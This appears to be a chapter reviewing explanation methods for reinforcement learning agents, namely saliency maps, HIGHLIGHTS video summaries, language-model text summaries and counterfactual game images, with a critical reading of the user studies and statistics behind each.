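In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) argued that both kinds of map highlight too much. In one of their chess positions, White moves a bishop to a square where it traps Black's queen and rook, and a white knight protects the bishop there. The white queen plays no part in this, but removing it weakens White's whole position and lowers every Q-value, so both earlier formulas mark it as important. Removing one of the black pawns improves a different bishop move, which changes the scores of the actions as a set but doesn't help explain the move White played.

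Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), deals with these two problems separately. It first turns the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b), summed over all actions b

Specificity is Δp, the fall in the chosen action's share when a feature is removed. If all Q-values drop equally, the shares stay the same and Δp is zero. For relevance, SARFA leaves out the chosen action, calculates the shares of the remaining actions before and after the removal, and measures how much they differ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It then combines the two:

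K = 1 / (1 + D)

saliency = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

This is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, which is low when either of them is low. An invented example with three possible moves shows how it works:

| Piece removed | Q of chosen move | Q of move B | Q of move C | Fall in Q of chosen move | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Queen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.59 |
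| Pawn | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.46 |

The fifth column is the object saliency from the Pac-Man study. SARFA removes the queen from the explanation and keeps the knight, as intended, but it doesn't remove the pawn. Without the relevance penalty (K = 1), the pawn would score 0.50, so the penalty lowers its score very little. D can be larger with more legal moves, which would strengthen the penalty, but the formula still reduces an irrelevant feature's score instead of filtering the feature out.

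Puri and colleagues tested the maps on 40 chess players with ratings between 1600 and 2000, which is a strong amateur level. Each player tried to solve 15 puzzles, with or without a map:

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 77.5 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67.0 seconds |
| Formula of Greydanus and colleagues | 40.8% | 71.0 seconds |
| Object saliency | 24.6% | 102.3 seconds |

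The paper reports no significance test. If each condition had a quarter of the 600 answers and the answers were independent, SARFA's advantage over no map would have a p-value of about 0.004. Answers from the same player aren't independent, so the true p-value is less certain. The text describes object saliency maps as "marginally better" than no map, but the published table shows they were far worse.

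The more important limitation is that players didn't have to learn anything about the chess engine to do the task. The maps explained the engine's move, so a good map gave players a hint by highlighting the pieces involved in the solution. That map would have helped them just as much if the engine had chosen its move for other reasons. The engine, Stockfish 10, also wasn't a reinforcement learning agent, since it searches ahead through possible moves and evaluates positions with hand-made rules. Towers and colleagues later included SARFA in their goal-identification study, which asks people about the agent.

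### Moving the bricks, the score and the enemies

If a saliency map is faithful, experiments on the agent should support the conclusions drawn from it. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) first looked at how often researchers had tested such conclusions. They searched 90 papers and, in 11 of them, found 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

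Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own on agents playing Breakout and Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. They used versions of the games that let them edit the game state. Blurring pixels produces screens that could never occur in play, and the network's response to them may not mean much. Moving an enemy in the game state produces a normal screen with the enemy in a different place.

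A popular claim about Breakout was that agents learn to aim at tunnels. Good agents often knock a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball bounces around above the wall, and the tunnel lights up on the saliency map, which seems to support the claim. If the claim is right, a tunnel in another place should light up too. The researchers shifted the brick pattern sideways and also tried moving the ball and paddle. The bright area didn't reliably follow the tunnel. It faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right. The agent may have learned something about one part of the screen rather than about tunnels in general. This result counts against the general claim, but the agent may still have aimed at the original tunnel, since the test measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball.

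In Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's own figure. One possible explanation was that the agent used the score to keep track of its route. Atrey and colleagues fixed the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected the agent's total reward, usually because it died early, so the score did matter. But the saliency of the score stayed much the same whether the agent coped fairly well or badly. The correlation between the change in object saliency and the change in reward was at most 0.27. (The text calls all but one of these correlations insignificant, whereas the appendix shows three of the four to be significant but small.)

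The last claim was that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies, based on the impression that enemies looked brighter when they were close. In blur-based maps, all five enemies were slightly brighter when near, with correlations between distance and brightness of −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved enemies closer or farther away, the relationship almost disappeared, and only one enemy still showed a significant effect, with a correlation of −0.13. Something else that tends to happen when enemies are near must have produced most of the original pattern.

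### Checking the maps against the network

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five methods on agents for four games. Huber had also worked on an experiment that added saliency maps to video summaries.

Huber and colleagues first ran a sanity check in which they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting with the output layer, and drew new maps each time. A map that depends on what the agent learned should change a lot. The maps of Greydanus and colleagues changed relatively little when the output layer was randomized, even though that layer most directly influences the decision. Huber and colleagues traced this to the formula, which adds up the changes for all actions. When they used only the chosen action, the maps became much more sensitive to the output layer. This supports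 the criticism that led to SARFA.

The second test started from a completely masked screen and uncovered the pixels in order of saliency, about 1.2% at a time. After each step the researchers measured the agent's Q-value for its original action and the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the agent generally expects in that state. If the map ranks the right pixels highest, both values recover quickly. With a black mask in Pac-Man, SARFA scored 1.70 for the advantage, compared with 0.15 for the method of Greydanus and colleagues and 0.06 for random maps. SARFA had the best advantage score of the standard versions in three of the four games. For the Q-value, covering patches with black did best in two games and another method, LIME, did best in the other two.

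These rankings depended on the mask. When Huber and colleagues masked the screen with random noise, random maps beat all the standard methods on advantage in two games. SARFA improved when it also used noise to make its maps, but that version did about as badly as random maps on the black-mask test. Such a score partly measures whether the method and the test alter the picture in the same way, so it is hard to say that any of these methods is faithful in general.

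*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) provides more encouraging evidence. The researchers added up the saliency on each object and averaged it over 50 screens. In Breakout, agents trained with two methods based on Q-values (DQN and QR-DQN) had about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with two actor-critic methods (A2C and PPO). When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents failed almost completely at times during training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score and the wall made no measurable difference to any of the agents.

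The maps thus pointed to a real weakness that the game scores had not revealed, and three other saliency methods showed the same heavy reliance on bricks. This supports relying on averages over many screens more than on any single map, but participants in the user studies usually had to interpret single maps. The result also shows that the bricks mattered to the agents, but not what the agents used them for.

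### Reading a strategy into a map

Viewers of a saliency map have to supply their own reason for a bright area. A bright ghost in Pac-Man could mean that the agent is avoiding it, chasing it or using it as a landmark. People tend to choose the reason that would make sense for a human player, and the agent's behaviour often fits that reason well enough.

Greydanus and colleagues studied a Pong agent whose saliency map, as the ball approached, was bright around the agent's own paddle but not around the ball. They concluded that the agent had memorised a sequence of moves that beat this opponent, and so hardly needed to watch the ball. This is plausible, because the game always responds in the same way. But if the map had been bright around the ball, they could just as easily have concluded that the agent was tracking it. An experiment could test the claim, for instance by changing how the opponent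 moves and checking whether the agent still wins. Atrey and colleagues included this claim and seven others from the paper in their survey, and found no follow-up experiment for any of the eight.

Atrey and colleagues still see the maps as a useful exploratory tool. They recommend writing down which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them and what behaviour should follow, then changing the game to test the prediction. One of the three tested claims in their survey had been checked in a similar way. Maps had suggested that a Pac-Man agent was memorising positions, so the researchers placed an extra pellet next to its usual route, and the agent went past without eating it.

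Greydanus and colleagues also found a use of this kind. Maps of some weak Ms. Pac-Man agents showed little response to the ghosts, so the researchers looked at the rewards and discovered that being caught carried no penalty. They could check this because they had access to the training set-up. The students who judged the Breakout agents and the participants who predicted Pac-Man's moves had only the clips and maps.

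## Choosing between agents from short video summaries

A saliency map covers a single screen, but someone choosing between two agents needs to know how each behaves across many situations. Watching full recordings would take hours, most of them uneventful. A policy summary reduces the recordings to a few clips, so researchers have to decide which clips to keep.

### How HIGHLIGHTS selects clips

A widely used method keeps the moments when the choice of action matters most. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, give the example of a car journey. Missing a turn in a city costs little if the next one is almost as good, but missing a motorway exit can mean a long delay. They define a state's importance as the gap between its best and worst Q-values:

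I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The maximum and minimum are over all actions a available in state s. Other researchers have used similar "critical states" to adjust people's trust in an agent.

The algorithm runs the agent through several games (50 in the experiments) and calculates the importance of each state as it comes up. It keeps a list of up to five of the best clips so far. Once the list is full, a new state gets in only if it is more important than the least important one on the list, which it replaces. Each clip lasts 40 steps, ten of them after the important state, so viewers see how the situation arose and what happened next. After picking a state, the algorithm skips the next 50 so that clips don't overlap.

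The most important moments in a game are often alike, so a second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state only with the most similar state already on the list, and replaces it if the new state is more important. A less important moment can then stay in the summary if no similar moment is more important.

Suppose a summary has room for two clips, and a Pac-Man agent meets these three states in three different games. The Q-values are invented:

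| State | Left | Right | Up | Best minus worst | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Power pill on the left | 20 | 15 | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| 2. Ghost on the right | 15 | 3 | 14 | 12 | 1 |
| 3. Ghost on the right, closer | 16 | 1 | 14 | 15 | 2 |

The first two states fill the list. When state 3 arrives, with an importance score of 15, the basic algorithm drops state 1, which has the lowest score, so the viewer sees two nearly identical escapes from a ghost. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV instead compares state 3 with state 2 and drops state 2, so the viewer sees one escape and one power pill.

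The last column shows a variant that later studies used for the Atari version of the game. It moves state 1 from last place to first. In states 2 and 3, one move is terrible but the other two are almost equally good, so the agent's choice between those two hardly matters. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the original formula has this weakness when there are many possible actions, because the worst one may be something the agent would never consider.

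### Picking the better Pac-Man

Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched summaries of two agents side by side, with the scores hidden, and chose which one they wanted to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for every correct choice.

In the first experiment, 40 people made these choices with HIGHLIGHTS summaries, with randomly selected clips and with the first clips from the agent's play. The odds of a correct choice were 2.38 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, so someone who would be right half the time with random clips would be right about 70% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. The paper gives p = 0.001 for this difference, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.008, which is still significant. In separate comparisons for each pair of agents, the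 difference was significant only for the choice between the 400-game and 2,000-game agents.

The odds ratio against the first clips was much larger, at 12.09, partly because those clips were misleading. The best agent took more risks at the start of a game, and some participants expected it to die soon.

The second experiment, with 48 people, compared the two versions of HIGHLIGHTS with random clips. Both versions beat random clips, with odds ratios of 3.06 for the basic version and 5.15 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV was significantly better than the basic version only for the hardest pair, the 200-game and 400-game agents, where the odds ratio was 4.2. Many participants said they chose between these two agents because the weaker one got caught in one of its clips or the stronger one ate ghosts.

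Those comments also show how much can depend on a single clip. Random clips could differ between participants, but each agent apparently had one fixed summary of each HIGHLIGHTS type. A different selection might not have shown the weaker agent dying. The experiment is good evidence that people did better with these particular summaries, but weaker evidence of how much HIGHLIGHTS would help with other agents.

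In the second experiment, participants chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident in their choices. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it left out.

### Adding saliency maps to the clips

Huber, Weitz, André and Amir tested video summaries and saliency maps together in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (preprint 2020, journal version 2021). Participants described the strategies of Pac-Man agents and chose between agents. Two of the four groups watched clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and the other two watched clips drawn at random from the agent's play, which mostly show situations the agent meets often. One group of each pair also saw saliency maps on the videos.

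This design separates the effect of the clips from that of the maps. People who saw selected clips did significantly better than those who saw random ones. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference in most comparisons, though there was some evidence that they helped people recognise what information an agent relied on.

It makes sense that the clips mattered more than the saliency maps. Most Pac-Man agents spend much of their time eating dots in corridors, where a cautious agent and a ghost hunter look similar. A clip that begins just before the agent eats a power pill is more useful because it shows whether the agent then turns round to chase the ghosts. A saliency map of the same scene would not show this. Saliency maps are also harder to follow in video, because the highlighted areas change from frame to frame while the viewer is trying to follow the game.

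The result covers only one kind of map, shown on video, so it doesn't show that explanations of single decisions are useless in a summary. A later experiment replaced the map with something easier to read.

### Replacing the maps with reward bars

Septon, Huber, André and Amir (2022) used the same two-by-two design, with reward bars instead of saliency maps, in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They tested 127 people on agents driving on a motorway and 159 on Pac-Man agents. Participants compared pairs of rewards, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, and said which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent.

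In both environments, participants who saw reward bars judged the agents' priorities better than those who didn't (p between 0.014 and 0.018 for the motorway, p < 0.001 for Pac-Man). Without the bars, participants judged better from HIGHLIGHTS clips than from ordinary ones in Pac-Man (p = 0.002), but not on the motorway, where the agents had fewer distinct ways to behave. The selection of states made no significant overall difference in either environment for participants who saw the bars.

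The selection probably mattered less because reward bars can reveal an agent's preference even in an uneventful state, while a video reveals it only if it includes a moment when the agent has to choose between two rewards. If an agent expects most of its future reward to come from normal pills, the bar for normal pills will often be the tallest wherever Pac-Man is. Septon and colleagues accept that the bars may have suited the task too well.

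The Pac-Man result also calls for caution because of how the researchers determined the correct answers. A maze contains far more normal pills than power pills, so the reward settings alone didn't show what each agent preferred. The researchers inferred this from the agent's Q-values and actions over several full games. The bars display parts of those same Q-values, so participants who saw them had some of the evidence behind the correct answers. This is less of a concern for the motorway result, because the rewards the researchers set showed the agents' priorities directly.

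People who saw the bars had still images, while the other groups had videos. The measured benefit of the bars is therefore what they added minus what people would have learned from movement, so the experiment may understate what bars could add to a video.

Septon and colleagues suggest that selected states still help when an agent's preferences are close. The success rates for two such agents were:

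| Explanation | Fast motorway driver | Ghost-hunting Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clips | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS clips | 26% | 30% |
| Ordinary states with bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS states with bars | 55% | 31% |

The motorway figures are consistent with this suggestion, but the confidence intervals for the two groups with bars overlap considerably. For the Pac-Man agent, every group scored below the 33% expected from guessing among the three answers. The selected clips seem to have made a common mistake less frequent without leading most people to the right answer.

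Ratings alone would not have shown most of these differences. On the motorway, confidence and satisfaction were about the same in all four groups. In Pac-Man, the three groups with some kind of explanation gave average ratings of 5.34 to 5.39, compared with 4.93 for ordinary clips. People were therefore about as satisfied with HIGHLIGHTS videos as with the bars, even though the bars helped them more.

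### Showing where two agents disagree

HIGHLIGHTS summarises each agent separately, which can waste clips when someone wants to compare two agents. If both agents run away from nearby ghosts, both summaries may consist mostly of escapes, even though the agents differ only in which way they turn at a junction with no ghosts nearby.

*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) instead looks for states in which the two agents would take different actions. Each clip starts from one of these states, so the viewer can compare what the agents do in the same situation. In the paper's user studies, people compared agents more successfully with these summaries than with HIGHLIGHTS. HIGHLIGHTS is already better than random clips for this task, so this is a harder test than many new methods have faced.

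The method needs a fixed set of actions. Two robots that can steer at any angle will almost never choose exactly the same one, so nearly every state would count as a disagreement. Many disagreements also have no lasting effect. If one robot swerves left and then right while the other does the reverse, they can end up in the same place.

*Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) deals with both problems by measuring how much the robots' actions differ at each step and how far apart the robots end up. The researchers tested this on robots crossing a simulated crowd of ten people. A search program controlled the simulation, put two robots through the same sequence of events, and looked for scenarios that drove them as far apart as possible.

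The researchers took three robots from different stages of training, and 40 people judged which robot in each pair was better. They were right in 114 of 120 judgements (95%) with the contrasting clips and 65 of 120 (54%) with clips from randomly generated scenarios. When they ranked all three robots, 26 of the 40 got the order right with contrasting clips and 12 with random ones. Guessing would give the right order one time in six.

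The effect is very large, but the study compared contrasting clips with random ones, so it doesn't show that choosing clips by contrast works better than choosing them by importance. The 120 correct or incorrect judgements are also based on only six contrasting clips, one for each pair of robots in each of two starting positions. The search looks for any large difference, so it can pick a clip in which the better robot happens to do badly. That evidently didn't happen often in these six clips, but the method doesn't prevent it.

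### How viewers fill in the gaps

Even a well-chosen summary shows only a tiny part of what an agent might encounter, so viewers have to guess how it would act in other situations. Some methods choose clips from which a viewer should be able to reconstruct the agent's policy, which requires assuming something about how viewers reason.

*Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) considers two ways a viewer might predict what an agent will do in new situations. With inverse reinforcement learning, the viewer infers the rewards behind the agent's actions and then works out what an agent with those rewards would do elsewhere. With imitation learning, the viewer expects the agent to act as it did in the most similar situation.

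Suppose a clip shows Pac-Man at a junction with dots on the left and a ghost on the right, and Pac-Man goes left. The viewer must then predict which way Pac-Man will turn at the same junction when the dots and ghost are swapped. A viewer who has inferred that Pac-Man seeks dots and avoids ghosts will predict a right turn, but one who mainly remembers that Pac-Man went left there will predict another left turn. The first viewer needs clips that reveal the rewards, while the second needs clips from many different places.

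In simulations, summaries built for one kind of reasoning sometimes worked badly for the other. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), a longer paper by the same team, added an experiment with people. It found that they reasoned differently in different contexts, and that matching the summary to their reasoning could improve their predictions. A selection method that assumes everyone infers rewards will therefore suit some tasks and not others. HIGHLIGHTS has no model of the viewer, so its success at helping people choose between agents doesn't imply that they can predict what those agents will do in new situations.

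### Extreme moments and ordinary behaviour

The main objection to HIGHLIGHTS is that it shows an unusual sample of the agent's behaviour. A viewer who sees an agent caught by a ghost in one clip out of five can't tell whether this happens in every game or once in 50, because the algorithm selects moments when a lot is at stake. Amir and Amir raise this worry themselves and recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is. Their participants often based a choice on a single event.

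The sample also depends on the agent's Q-value estimates. A poorly trained agent may underestimate the importance of a dangerous moment, so its summary could leave out the situations where it is weakest. Inaccurate Q-values could also make harmless moments look important. Even an agent that plays well can have misleading Q-values, like the tank agent, which overestimates the danger of hitting friends.

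The evidence is mixed on how much it matters that HIGHLIGHTS shows unusual moments rather than typical play. In the Pac-Man experiments, people chose better agents with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips. Unselected footage could also give an unfair impression, as the opening clips of the best agent did. But people can choose the better agent and still have the wrong idea of how either one normally plays, for example if the clips make both look equally reckless.

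*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that earlier user studies had focused on how proficient people thought an agent was. It argues for also selecting moments other than those with the largest gap in value, and its user study found that a variety of moments was important for understanding an agent's strengths and limitations. This partly supports the objection, since it suggests that a summary built on one criterion leaves something out.

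A more direct test would show people an agent's summary and then ask how often the agent does a particular thing. Amir and Amir didn't ask this, and neither did Septon and colleagues. The closest evidence comes from a study in which people read or watched a summary and then had to recognise agents in other footage.

### Summaries written by a language model

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) replaced the clips with text. The system records 50 complete runs of an agent and uses fixed rules to turn each observation and action into a sentence. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, then describes the agent's general behaviour from the whole record. Because the record covers complete runs, the description can include ordinary behaviour as well as decisive moments.

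The study used a small grid world where an agent has to find a key and unlock a door. One agent could see well ahead, one could see only a three-by-three area, and one acted at random. The 192 participants watched a two-minute video of one of the first two agents, then rated a written summary and a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video of that agent. They rated the text much higher, and 75.5% thought the text was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour.

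They then matched summaries to agents. Each question gave a summary and three videos of about 20 seconds, and the participant picked the video that showed the same agent as the summary. Half of the participants saw written summaries and half saw HIGHLIGHTS videos. Both groups did better than chance on all three questions, and they did not differ significantly on any of them. This slightly weakens the main objection to the HIGHLIGHTS videos, since people who had seen an agent's decisive moments could often recognise it in other footage. The test was not very demanding, though, because one of the three agents acted at random and never opened the door.

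The abstract's claim that the written summaries "match or surpass" the videos on this task is too generous. The odds ratios for the three questions were 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39, so neither format did better on all three. With this many participants, the test could plausibly miss a twofold or larger difference in the odds of a correct answer on each question. Everyone had also already seen both kinds of summary for one of the agents, along with the two-minute video, which made the groups less distinct than they seem and could have hidden a real difference.

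On the question about the short-sighted agent, people with the written summary were significantly more confident (p = 0.0008) but not significantly more accurate. Some participants liked the text because it gave reasons. One wrote that the agent seemed to turn at random corners in the video and that "The summary explains why." But the language model was given only the agent's running reward and descriptions of what the agent observed and did. It had no access to the agent's network or Q-values, so it could only infer reasons from behaviour, much as a human observer would.

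Six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning watched two-minute videos of six agents and compared written summaries of the agents with their impressions. They agreed with 82% of the claims in the summaries, counting partial agreement as half. Some of the remaining claims may have been true but not visible in the videos. Others may have been invented, such as the claim that one agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". None of the three students who assessed that agent accepted this claim.

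## Finding a flawed agent from altered game images

A summary can only show situations that came up while the agent was playing. A counterfactual state is a situation that didn't come up. Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, applied the idea to agents that play from the screen image. If an agent takes action a in state s, a counterfactual state s′ for a different action a′ is the solution to this problem:

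minimise d(s, s′) subject to π(s′) = a′

Here π is the agent's policy and d measures how much the two states differ. Suppose Pac-Man turns left at a junction even though the nearest pill is on the right. Either the agent is avoiding a ghost on the right or it hasn't learned the shorter route. If it turns right in the same maze without the ghost, the ghost was the reason it turned left.

### Drawing a screen that never happened

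An altered image can satisfy this definition without helping a person understand the agent, because pixel changes too small for a person to see can make a neural network choose a different action. The altered image also has to look like the game. Olson's team tried an existing method for image classifiers, but it returned either the original screen or one covered in "snow".

In their own method, the agent's network turns a screen into 256 internal numbers and then turns those into a probability for each action. A separate encoder compresses the screen into 16 numbers. During training, another network learns to predict the agent's action probabilities from the 16 numbers, while the encoder learns to make this impossible. The 16 numbers should therefore describe only the parts of the screen that don't affect the action. A generator then learns to redraw the screen from the 16 numbers and the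 action probabilities.

To get a counterfactual state, the method leaves the 16 numbers alone and changes the action probabilities. It can't simply set the probability of a′ to 1, because the agent never produces such an extreme output and the generator would draw a poor image. Instead, it searches for a realistic internal state z that is close to the original one, z₀, and favours a′:

minimise ‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(z, a′))

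The first term keeps z near the original, and the second falls as the probability of a′ rises. The generator uses the probabilities from the new internal state to draw the altered screen. The procedure does not check that the agent would choose a′ when given the finished image.

Thirty people who were not machine learning experts rated screens from Space Invaders on a scale from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real screens averaged 4.97, generated ones 4.00, and ones from a simplified version of the method 1.93. The paper reports that the difference between real and generated screens was non-significant (p = 0.458), which is hard to reconcile with a gap of almost a full point. A non-significant difference also wouldn't show that the generated screens looked real.

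The participants also rated their understanding of the agent before and after seeing ten counterfactual states. The ratings rose for 15 people, fell for eight and stayed the same for seven (one-sided p = 0.098). This is weak evidence because the ratings were self-reported and there was no control group. Olson and colleagues acknowledged that an objective measure would be better, and their next study used one.

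### A Space Invaders agent that can't see its own ship

In Space Invaders, the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen, shoots at rows of aliens and hides from their bullets behind three barriers. For *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), Olson, Khanna and colleagues trained one normal agent and one that couldn't see its own ship because a mask covered that part of its input. The two agents had almost the same average score.

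Sixty non-experts played the game for five minutes and then watched each agent play a full game. They said which agent was malfunctioning, or that they couldn't tell, and whether it was blind to the aliens, bullets, ship or barriers. After a tutorial, they examined 20 screens, ten per agent, in random order. Each screen came with an altered version in which the agent would supposedly act differently, and a copy of the original with the changes highlighted.

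Half the participants saw generated screens, and the other half saw real screens from a store of 25 million. Each real screen was chosen because the agent's internal numbers for it were close to those for the original screen, but the agent's action was different. For every screen, participants ticked the objects they thought the agent was paying attention to. They then saw their own total ticks for each agent, added up by the software, and answered the original questions again.

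| Answer | Generated screens: before | After | Real screens: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the flawed agent | 17 | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Chose the normal agent | 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Couldn't tell | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Named the correct flaw | 0 | 18 | 0 | 5 |

With generated screens, the share of people who found the flawed agent rose from 57% to 90%, and 60% correctly named the flaw. With real screens, the share who found it fell from 63% to 47%, although the drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). One passage in the paper says both kinds of explanation significantly improved detection, but this claim contradicts the paper's own table.

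The paper's significance tests treat the answers before and after as if they came from different people, but the improvement with generated screens is still significant in a paired test. At most 13 people can have switched to the right answer and three away from it. That case gives p = 0.02, and any other possible case gives a smaller value. The two groups also differed clearly at the end, with an exact test on the counts giving p = 0.0006 for finding the agent and about 0.001 for naming the flaw.

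Both groups answered the same questions twice and saw their own totals, so a second attempt alone is unlikely to explain the result. But the study had no group that repeated the task without any altered screens. If the real screens confused people, as many participants reported, the difference between the groups overstates how much the generated screens helped.

All 60 participants said their explanation was useful, including those whose group did worse after seeing it. Ratings alone would have made the two methods look equally good.

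### Why this flaw was easy to show

Olson and colleagues tried other flaws first. An agent that could see only half the screen stayed in that half, and an agent that couldn't see bullets spent most of the game hiding. Viewers would have noticed both without an explanation. Hiding the barriers from the agent made no difference because it learned where they were, and agents that couldn't see the aliens never became good players. That left blindness to the ship, which didn't show in the videos or the score.

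That is a reasonable way to design a test, since nobody needs an explanation for an obvious defect. But the study covers only one flaw, and that flaw suits the method very well. The agent can't see the ship, so the ship's position has little bearing on its next action. The position should therefore remain among the 16 numbers, and the generator should draw the ship where it was. The ship never moved in the flawed agent's generated screens, but it sometimes moved in the normal agent's. Real screens often showed the ship in a different place, which hid the flaw.

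A participant could therefore succeed by noticing which object never changed, without working out why any change would lead to a different action. The tick boxes and totals made this even easier. One participant wrote that the bar graph of their own answers had influenced them most.

Before seeing the explanations, none of the 60 participants named the ship as the blind spot, although random guessing would identify both the right agent and its flaw 12.5% of the time. People probably assumed that an agent that steers its ship well must be able to see it. The altered screens corrected that assumption for more than half of the group. It is less clear how they would help people find a flaw such as overreacting to a bullet, where the agent sees the object but responds to it badly.

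The researchers also raised a training setting for the flawed agent from its usual 50 to 100, to make the changes in its generated screens easier to see. The higher setting may account for some of the visible difference between the two agents' screens.

### Telling apart three Pac-Man agents

*GANterfactual-RL*, which Olson co-wrote, aimed for a harder test in which people had to understand different strategies. One Pac-Man agent learned from the game's normal rewards, which favour eating blue ghosts. Another earned reward only for power pills, and a third earned one point for every step it survived.

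The team also replaced the image generator. Its method groups screens by the action the agent takes, then trains a generator to translate a screen from one group to another, much as existing networks turn horses in photographs into zebras. Training rewards the generator for producing a screen that looks real, that a second network assigns to the desired action, and that can be translated back into the original. The last requirement discourages unnecessary changes.

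In the preregistered study, a control group saw five screens for each agent, along with the action it took in each. The screens came from HIGHLIGHTS, the method for picking decisive moments. Two other groups also saw a counterfactual state for each screen, made with either the older or the newer method, and could move a slider to blend one image into the other. The researchers recruited 30 people per group and kept 30, 28 and 23 after exclusions.

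For each agent, participants chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. They earned one point per agent if they chose the right object and no wrong ones. Pac-Man never counted as wrong, because all three agents relied on his position. The control group averaged 0.80 out of three points, the group with older images 1.18 and the group with newer images 1.65. The group with newer images scored higher than both the control group (p = 0.001) and the group with older images (p = 0.038).

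The older images may also have helped, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The researchers had predicted that these images would mislead people, and their one-sided test of that prediction gave p = 0.953. This corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.09, with the effect in the opposite direction from the prediction.

The exclusions may have favoured the explanation groups. One reason for removing participants was that they never looked at the counterfactual states, which could not apply to the control group. The control group lost nobody, while the group with newer images lost seven people. If those seven were mostly careless, the control group kept people who would have been removed from the other groups.

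The scoring may also have helped the groups with higher scores, which picked Pac-Man more often. People who chose the right object lost the point if they also chose a wrong one, but not if their second choice was Pac-Man. He often moves in altered screens, so the images may have led some people to choose him second instead of a wrong object.

Understanding the agents' goals better did not help participants choose between them. When asked which agent in each pair would score more and which would survive longer, no group did significantly better than another. One difficulty is that answering correctly depends on knowing the game. The agent trained to survive lasted about nine times as long as the one trained on normal rewards, but scored less than half as many points. A participant who correctly recognised it as the cautious agent could still wrongly expect it to score more.

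People who saw explanations were less satisfied than people who saw none. After the first task, the control group's average satisfaction was 3.77 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.20 for the group with older images (p = 0.004). The paper reports only that the group with newer images was no more satisfied than the control group. But the one-sided p-value for that comparison is 0.996, so a test in the opposite direction would give about 0.004. The group with newer images was evidently less satisfied too, even though it had learned the most. Several participants complained about visual errors in the images, and interpreting the images also took effort.

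### When the altered image doesn't change the action

A counterfactual state makes a claim that researchers can check by giving the image to the agent. Validity is the share of images for which the agent takes the promised action:

validity = images that produce action a′ / all images tested

| Agent | Newer method | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, normal rewards | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Pac-Man, power pills | 0.49 | 0.20 |
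| Pac-Man, survival | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Space Invaders, normal | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Space Invaders, can't see ship | 0.53 | 0.17 |

The older method's figures are close to chance. The Pac-Man agents had five actions and the Space Invaders agents had six. If the promised actions were spread evenly, an image unrelated to the promised action would produce that action 20% of the time in Pac-Man and 17% in Space Invaders.

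The newer method does much better, but its generator also trains without direct feedback from the agent. The second network only learns to imitate the agent's choices, so an image can lead that network to the intended action but not the agent. Results also depend on how the training data is prepared. When the researchers skipped steps such as removing duplicate screens and balancing the actions, validity for the Pac-Man agent with normal rewards fell from 0.59 to 0.45.

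The test may be a little too harsh. These agents normally receive four successive frames, which show how objects are moving, but the researchers gave them four copies of the same altered image. Some images may have failed because nothing on the screen moved. Testing four copies of each unaltered frame would show how often the lack of motion alone changes the agent's action, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

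Even so, many of the explanations participants saw were probably false. Each explanation group in the Pac-Man study saw 15 altered images. At the measured rates, about eight would work with the newer method and about three with the older one, though the actual numbers could differ because the study used a restricted set of alternative actions. In the Space Invaders study, the tutorial described the altered screen to participants as showing the smallest change needed for a different action. According to the later measurements, that was true of fewer than one in five such images.

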